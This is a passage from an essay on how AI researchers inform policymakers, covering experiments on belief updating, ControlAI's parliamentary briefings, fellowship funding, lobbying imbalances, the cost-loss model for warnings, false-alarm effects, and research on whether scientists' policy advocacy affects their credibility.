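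About 32% of municipalities in the comparison group used reminders. Attending the session raised that probability by 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3, 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21). Because most invited mayors did not attend, every 100 invitations led to only about four more municipalities using reminders, which is still a good result for a short talk.

Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was cheap, easy to carry out and uncontroversial. They also can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well. Few AI policies are so easy to adopt. An official who learns that a model can help design a pathogen can't solve the problem by sending letters, and a powerful company may oppose whatever solution the official chooses.

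Even officials who accept new evidence may misjudge how strong it is. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested this on 400 people, of whom 21% were policymakers and the rest aid agency staff and researchers. In the main test, participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, spreading their guesses over a range of possible results. They then saw hypothetical study results and estimated again. These results were randomly better or worse than participants had predicted, and had wide, narrow or no confidence intervals.

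Participants changed their minds more in response to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to the confidence intervals. These biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence justified, and to consider a range of effects that was 31% too narrow. Researchers were no less biased than policymakers. The policymakers started out more confident than the researchers, although they reported knowing less about the programmes.

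If this holds for AI, an official who hears METR's estimate of a model's time horizon will probably forget the very wide confidence interval around it. Participants in Vivalt and Coville's study handled uncertainty better when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals, so it might help to tell the official how few long tasks METR used. The bias towards good news could also lead officials to discount alarming test results, but nobody has shown that a finding about school enrolment carries over to warnings about AI.

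### ControlAI's campaign in Westminster

The most detailed account of briefing lawmakers about AI is *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by the campaigner García Martínez. It describes 140 introductory meetings she held for ControlAI between September 2024 and February 2026. In all but 14, she met the lawmaker in person, not just the staff. About 42% of the meetings were with MPs, 35% with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

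ControlAI asked each lawmaker to support a public statement. Its signatories note that leading scientists and company heads consider reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, describe superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Several MPs and aides warned García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 lawmakers had signed by February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the number had passed 125.

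Her practical lessons are plausible. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get, and after 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to colleagues. A lawmaker's party mattered less than whether they had studied computer science or worked on similar problems, such as the environment. After one lawmaker interrupted her to ask what they could do about the threat, she started bringing up possible next steps much earlier in meetings.

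lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, calculates that 48.5% of lawmakers who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign, and ranks the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI and includes some of its staff, and declares this conflict of interest. The speed also depends on the starting date. lgonza counts 125 signatures in 16 months from December 2024, or nearly eight a month. From García Martínez's first briefings in September 2024, it took 20 months, or about six a month.

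Unlike the experiments, this campaign had no comparison group. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more worried about it than those who decline, and some might have signed after only reading about AI in a newspaper. García Martínez says that deepfakes and the visible pace of AI made her job easier. A signature also doesn't show that a lawmaker is worried about extinction, since someone who mainly wanted rules against deepfakes could sign because of the call for regulation.

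Besides gathering signatures, the campaign helped bring about two debates in the House of Lords and Sobel's amendment and bill, with about three staff working on Parliament. It has not changed government policy so far.

### Who pays for independent advice

A fellow can work in a legislator's office for a year or more, while a briefing lasts only an hour. The office decides what the fellow works on, and an outside organisation usually pays. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy was a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

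Critics told Politico that this network was steering Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately. Open Philanthropy's ties to the industry added to the suspicion, since Moskovitz had invested early in Anthropic. Horizon's director replied that the programme did not exist to pursue any particular policy agenda.

Both sides could be right, because a fellow may follow the office's instructions faithfully and still affect which dangers the legislator hears about if the funder tends to support people who worry about certain dangers. But there's little evidence that the fellows got the policies they wanted. Critics were especially worried about a licensing system for advanced AI, which could have protected the largest developers from competition, and Congress never passed one.

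In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND defended its independence. The order's reporting requirements were among the most important measures any outside adviser had obtained on AI, but they ended when President Trump revoked the order.

Politico also reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Those companies had a more obvious stake in the Senate's decisions than Moskovitz did.

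Fellowships funded by Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) place technical specialists in congressional offices, which lack the money to hire many themselves. Ending the fellowships would remove a possible source of bias, but it would also make those offices more dependent on lobbyists. It would be better to publish who pays for each fellow and to keep fellows away from bills that directly affect their funder's investments.

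### How this compares with industry lobbying

Industry has far more people making its case. A blogger quoted by García Martínez counted 299 federal lobbyists working for four companies in 2024: 126 for Amazon, 90 for Alphabet, 65 for Meta and 18 for OpenAI. Many of them presumably spent most of their time on tax, privacy or competition law. A fellow who helps write a bill may also have more influence than several lobbyists trying to get a meeting about it. The imbalance on AI is therefore smaller than these totals suggest, though probably still large.

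Election spending is harder for researchers to match. García Martínez cites reports that technology companies and investors were raising up to $200 million for two political funds before the 2026 congressional elections. Legislators lose nothing by ignoring a researcher's paper, but they may face a well-financed opponent if they anger the funds' donors. Anthropic's gift to a group that supports safeguards narrows the gap only a little.

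In Britain, lgonza examined official records of ministers' meetings from October 2024 to December 2025 and found at least 530 about AI, of which 314 were at the technology department. There, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings at the department, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across government.

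Ministers have good reasons to meet companies that build data centres and employ people, and a meeting doesn't prove influence. lgonza acknowledges that ControlAI mostly approached ordinary MPs and peers, who rarely decide government policy, so its low count partly reflects its own strategy. The count of 28 is harder to explain because it covers universities and charities as well as campaigners. At that rate, the technology department's ministers heard from someone outside industry about AI roughly twice a month.

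### Who goes unheard

Researchers who study harms that AI already causes have long complained that governments listen more readily to warnings about future harms. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, more than 100 organisations and experts, including trade unions and digital rights groups, told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in a letter that the event was excluding the people AI affects most. The summit kept its focus on frontier models.

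Access to legislators probably matters more than their interest, which doesn't seem to be lacking. The state legislators whom Schiff and Schiff emailed were just as willing to read about ethical problems as about competition with China. But a company that sells facial recognition can pay someone to visit a legislator every month, whereas a researcher who documents wrongful arrests has to fit such visits around teaching. Donors who worry most about extinction have also paid for fellows and briefings on a scale that few funders have matched for research on discrimination.

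Legislatures with the fewest resources may need advice most but be the least likely to engage with it. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that well-resourced legislatures engaged much more with the researchers' emails. Legislators in some American states meet for only a month a year and have few staff. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were more responsive than others, so there is demand for advice that reaches them in time.

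Researchers in poorer countries have a harder time reaching policymakers. Okolo and Raji note that few of these researchers appear at the leading AI conferences, where many of the experts who advise governments build their reputations. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, and almost no university there can afford to train a major model. More countries are modeling their laws on the EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles, although most poorer countries had no part in writing either.

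Leaving these researchers out changes which risks governments consider. When the African Union consulted dozens of experts from across the continent for its AI strategy, their list of risks included electronic waste, data centres' demand for water, and the loss of indigenous knowledge. Frontier safety reports seldom discuss these at length.

Officials may not notice that local evidence is missing. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues found that 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, gave studies from the United States as much weight as studies from Colombia and Jamaica. No comparable Brazilian study was available, and the officials might have preferred one. But if officials elsewhere behave the same way, American research on AI could shape policy in countries where the technology works differently, for instance because models handle the local languages badly.

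Money could help with some of this. Von Knebel notes that Canada's energy regulator pays non-profit groups and individuals outside the industry to prepare evidence and attend its hearings. An AI regulator could do the same for researchers who have relevant findings but can't afford to present them. It would also have to accept applications from abroad to reach, for example, a researcher in Nairobi with evidence about a model built in California.

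## When experts should warn, and whether they should recommend policy

A researcher who gets a minister's attention has to judge whether her evidence justifies a warning. Meteorologists face this problem often, and a simple rule called the cost-loss model helps them with it. Suppose a precaution costs C and would avert a loss of L if the danger is real. Taking the precaution costs C either way, while going without it costs p × L on average, where p is the probability of the danger. The precaution therefore pays, on average, when:

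p > C/L

### A worked example

If the precaution costs 1 and would avert a loss of 10, the threshold is 10%. Officials who put the probability of the danger at 5% should not take the precaution unless new evidence raises their estimate above the threshold.

Suppose they can consult two advisers. A selective adviser warns in 80% of cases where the danger is real and 20% of cases where it isn't. An anxious adviser warns in 95% of cases where the danger is real and 80% of cases where it isn't. The table shows how each adviser would do in 2,000 cases, 100 of which involve a real danger.

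| | Selective adviser | Anxious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 80 | 95 |
| False alarms | 380 | 1,520 |
| Real dangers missed | 20 | 5 |
| Probability of danger after a warning | 17% | 6% |
| Average cost of always following the adviser | 0.33 | 0.83 |

Officials should act on the selective adviser's warning because it raises the probability above the threshold. They should not act on the anxious adviser's warning, which leaves the probability at about 6%, even though she misses fewer real dangers. Ignoring both advisers would result in an average loss of 0.5, which is less than the average loss from following every warning from the anxious one.

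The value of a warning depends on how much more likely the adviser is to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. The selective adviser is four times as likely, and the anxious adviser only 1.2 times. Officials in this example need a ratio of at least 2.1 to justify acting, so an adviser who nearly always warns gives them little reason to act, however sincere she is. Her silence is much more informative, because it lowers the probability of danger from 5% to 1.3%. Officials should therefore take notice when a habitual critic of AI companies says that a model looks safe.

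Even the selective adviser's warnings are false alarms 83% of the time. There is a more than 50% chance that her first three warnings would all be false, so an official who stopped listening after three false alarms could easily lose a useful adviser.

The model has serious limits. Nobody knows these rates for real AI advisers. The model treats the precaution as all or nothing, whereas officials can often start with a small precaution and wait for more evidence. It also measures all harms on one scale, although a delayed medicine and a blackout are hard to compare.

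Extreme losses cause particular trouble because they make the threshold very low. If L were 10,000, it would be 0.01%, and officials would take the precaution at their original 5% without hearing from anyone. A campaigner could then justify almost any measure by describing a big enough disaster. Officials therefore need to ask how anyone arrived at the small probability, and whether the precaution could itself do great harm.

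### What false alarms do to trust

The basic model also assumes that people respond to the hundredth warning as they did to the first. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) modifies the model so that fewer people comply as false alarms increase. A forecaster may then do better by warning less often than the simple rule implies, because more people will act when she does warn.

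LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, looked for this effect in a laboratory. Their 354 participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads overnight. Salting cost $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting paid when the chance of a freeze was above 20%. A computer program gave advice, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salting.

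InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes a study in which participants received advice about freezing weather. When false alarms rose from 64% of recommendations to 68%, participants trusted the advice less, followed it less and made worse decisions, though the effect was moderate. Cutting false alarms slightly made no significant difference. Cutting them a lot also led to worse decisions, because a program that advised action only when the chance of freezing reached 40% missed 11 of the 18 freezes. Telling participants the probability of a freeze along with the advice helped more than reducing false alarms did.

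About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and studies of real warnings conflict on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to later ones. Research from 2009 co-written by the economist Dan Sutter, described in the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, found that tornadoes kill and injure more people where recent false alarms have been more common. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether residents took protective action. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Deaths and injuries are stronger evidence than survey answers, because people may overstate how carefully they respond, but places with many false alarms may also have more casualties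 for other reasons.

Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, notes that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, although repeated false alarms are a bigger problem. A testing institute that wrongly warns about a model should therefore publish what it got wrong. But AI warnings are much rarer and more varied than weather warnings, so officials have fewer chances to learn how reliable the warnings are.

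### When experts say too little

Fear of causing alarm can lead experts to give false reassurance. In early 2009, months of small tremors worried people in the central Italian city of L'Aquila, and a local technician was predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas, a method seismologists consider unreliable. On 31 March, the government's commission on major risks met in the city. Around the time of the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, wrongly told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they were releasing energy. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

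In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeal court cleared the scientists two years later and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence. The prosecution's main complaint was that false reassurance had led some residents to stay indoors, although people often describe the case as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do.

The chance of a major earthquake that week was low, so evacuating the whole city would probably have failed the cost-loss test. Spending a night outdoors after a strong tremor, as some families traditionally did, was so little trouble that it could have passed. A single verdict of "safe" or "dangerous" can't serve both decisions, but an adviser who gives a probability lets people decide which precautions are worth taking.

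In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that climate scientists tend to understate danger, a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". The IPCC predicted in 2001 that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. The panel's 2007 projection of a 18 to 59 cm rise by 2100 left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because existing models handled them badly. Soon afterwards, some scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

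Brysse and colleagues attribute this partly to scientific culture, which values restraint, and partly to fear of being accused of alarmism. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole formed. The Washington Times accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011, a hole comparable to some over Antarctica did open over the Arctic.

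This evidence covers only a few measurements, and the IPCC's first report predicted more warming than followed. Alexis Berg, a climate researcher writing for Science Feedback, says scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. The bias is still plausible, and Brysse and colleagues suggest it may be stronger in groups that have to agree on a text. Officials who read a consensus report on AI should ask which dangers it left out for lack of a good model, because those dangers aren't necessarily small.

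### AI warnings in hindsight

Experts on AI have made both kinds of mistake. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Five years later, hospitals in several countries were short of radiologists. If medical schools had followed his advice, the shortage would have been worse. Hinton later acknowledged that he had spoken too broadly and got the timing wrong.

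A warning from 2018 was more accurate than Hinton's forecast. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 researchers, said that attackers could use synthetic speech to impersonate people. Six years later, New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice. Hinton's forecast depended on hospitals reorganising their work, and defenders of the normal-technology view expect that kind of change to be slow, whereas fraudsters can use synthetic speech as soon as they have the software.

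Two examples chosen with hindsight can't show how reliable AI experts are. To measure that, someone would have to collect all their warnings, including the forgotten ones, and count how many came true by the date given. Vague warnings couldn't be scored.

A warning that states a probability is hard to judge by whether the event happens. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* describes villagers who call a boy an alarmist because he warned of a 5% chance of a wolf and no wolf came, though his estimate could have been exactly right. If he gave 20 such warnings and the chance really was 5% each time, there would still be a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that no wolf ever appeared. Officials can't test an expert's estimates against repeated outcomes for a catastrophe that could happen only once, but they can check the same expert's predictions about smaller matters, such as which tasks next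 year's models will complete.

### Pielke's four roles

An expert who decides to warn must also decide whether to say what officials should do. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles that scientists can choose. The engineer who found that a new model could attack water companies' pumps could take any of them.

| Role | What the expert does | Example |
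|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes findings and leaves others to use them | Writes a paper on how well models find software flaws |
| Science arbiter | Answers officials' factual questions | Tells a minister how often the attack succeeds |
| Issue advocate | Argues for a particular policy | Urges the minister to delay the model's release |
| Honest broker | Sets out the range of policy options | Compares delaying the release, repairing the software and warning water companies |

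Pielke considers all four legitimate and thinks the right choice depends on the dispute. When a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so people mainly need to know where it is going. More facts won't settle a dispute about abortion, because people disagree about values. The case of the water pumps is more like the tornado, since nobody wants them to fail. Whether to ban superintelligence is more like the abortion dispute, because people who agreed on the risk could still disagree about how much progress to give up to avoid it.

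Pielke mainly criticises experts who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science. A researcher might say that "the evidence requires" a licensing system. Evidence could show that a model is dangerous, but choosing licences over liability or public funding for defences also depends on what people value. Open advocacy is better because listeners know to look for other views.

METR is mostly a science arbiter, as is the UN panel when it keeps to its rule against recommending policy. ControlAI is an issue advocate. The Office of Technology Assessment was an honest broker for Congress. The broker's role suits an organisation better than an individual, because few people know enough about computer security, water supply and law to compare all the options fairly. Brokers also have more influence than the name suggests, because ministers may never consider an option, such as a ban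 or doing nothing, if the broker leaves it off the list.

### Why enough evidence is partly a question of values

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that even a pure scientist can't avoid value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he said we should demand much more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk.

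Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report probabilities and let others decide what to do. This works well for weather forecasts, and LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that people use probabilities sensibly.

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, argued in 2000 that scientists make value judgements before they have a probability to report. She examined research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which growths were malignant. A scientist who classifies borderline cases as malignant will miss fewer real dangers but raise more false alarms.

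AI testers face similar choices. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. A tester who stops after 20 attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success (0.99²⁰), and may report that the model can't do it. After 200 attempts, the chance of seeing none falls to 13%. More attempts cost more, so the tester has to decide how much to spend to avoid missing the danger.

Douglas holds that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must never take the place of evidence. A tester can reasonably run more attempts because a pathogen could kill millions, but that danger doesn't justify counting a failed attempt as a success. She should also publish how many attempts she ran, so that officials who would weigh the errors differently can judge the result.

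### The case for and against advocacy by AI researchers

Some of the best-known AI researchers have become advocates. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, signed that year's open letter calling for a pause. The main argument for advocacy is that few people understand frontier models, and most of those people work for AI companies. If independent researchers only answer questions, ministers may hear policy proposals mostly from lobbyists. A researcher who believes one option is far safer than the others could also mislead people by presenting all the options neutrally.

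Brysse and colleagues also ask what credibility is for if scientists protect their reputations by keeping quiet instead of alerting people to real hazards.

One argument against advocacy is that expertise in AI doesn't extend to policy. Hinton knew a great deal about neural networks when he advised against training radiologists, but much less about hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy, because forecasters have no similar past events or well-tested theory to base them on. They advocate policies themselves, so they object to basing policy on these estimates rather than to advocacy. Their objection doesn't apply to a warning about a software flaw that a tester can demonstrate.

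Others can also use an advocate's words for their own purposes. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research. Meta had a stake in the argument because it released its own models openly at the time, and other companies had a stake in the restrictions LeCun opposed.

The most common worry is that experts will lose trust. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing credibility with the public from the fear that colleagues will doubt a scientist's objectivity. Researchers have run several experiments on whether advocacy lowers public trust.

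### What advocacy does to trust

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The mildest version described a recent finding, others discussed risks or called for action in general, and the strongest endorsed a specific policy, either limiting carbon dioxide from coal plants or building more nuclear power plants. Wilson's credibility fell noticeably only when he called for more nuclear plants.

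This suggests that which policy an expert recommends matters more than whether they recommend one. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern among 2,453 Americans who read extracts from a scientist's newspaper article. Readers rated the scientist 0.38 points less credible on an eight-point scale when he called for compulsory flu vaccination than when he only described the dangers of flu. Recommending a policy on severe weather raised his credibility by about 0.3 points, whether or not the policy was controversial.

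Endorsing a politician is much riskier. In 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told about half of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the rest about the journal's new visual design. Learning of the endorsement caused a large drop, of 0.85 standard deviations, in Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed. When participants were offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for one from *Nature*. Learning of the endorsement cut that share by 14 percentage points.

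The journal's endorsement also slightly reduced Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, including those who had no part in it, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

The two sets of results are compatible. One of Kotcher's co-authors explained in The Conversation that Wilson never mentioned a party or a candidate, and that participants rated all his statements as more scientific than political. The experiment also tested only one short post. Eos, a science news magazine, pointed out that people might react differently to a rally, to advocacy by an institution, or to advocacy on another subject.

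Evidence on protests has since answered part of that question. In a study of 2,856 Americans, *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) found that an environmental scientist could join a climate protest without losing credibility, even if it involved breaking the law. But the scientist's involvement did not change people's support for oil and gas drilling. Researchers who worry only about their reputations may therefore be overlooking the likelier risk that they won't change anyone's mind.

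For AI researchers, these experiments support recommending policies openly and staying out of elections. That advice is harder to follow now that AI companies and investors are financing rival political groups, because an employer's donations may make a researcher look partisan. None of the participants was a minister or legislator, and officials may be less forgiving than the public. Collin Burns, for example, reportedly lost the top job at CAISI partly because of his past at Anthropic.

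### Who decides how much risk to accept

Most people seem willing to hear scientists' recommendations. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) found that only 23% of people disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, though right-leaning and conservative people were less keen on scientists' involvement in policymaking. People can want to hear from scientists without wanting them to make the decisions. According to *An anchor in troubled times*, 81% of people in Germany said in April 2020 that decisions about COVID-19 should be based on science, but opinion was more divided on whether scientists should get involved in politics.

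The cost-loss model helps separate warning from recommending policy. Experts are best placed to estimate the probability of a danger and how much a precaution would reduce it. They have no special authority to decide how many jobs or new medicines a society should give up for a safer electricity supply. The people who pay for a precaution are often not the people it protects. Delaying a model's release costs the developer and its customers money, while a failed pump harms families who may never have used the model. Elected governments have the best claim to settle such conflicts, because voters can remove them and courts can review what they do.

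Governments already set limits on acceptable risk for other dangers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, generally treats an industrial risk as intolerable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year. For workers the limit is 1 in 1,000. Engineers estimate whether a plant meets these limits, but they don't set them. Frontier AI developers mostly set their own limits, so the organisations that profit from a release also decide how much danger to the public is acceptable.

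A legislature could set such limits for AI too, but a numerical limit would be hard to enforce while experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. If-then triggers like those Xavier recommends would be more practical. Legislators would choose which AI abilities set them off, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon.

Elections give governments less authority when the danger crosses borders. American voters can hold their government responsible for a model built in California, but a catastrophe could do just as much harm to people in Kenya or Britain, who have no vote in American elections. Future generations can't vote either. Other governments can object at the UN's Global Dialogue, but a few companies and their home governments still decide how much risk everyone else runs.
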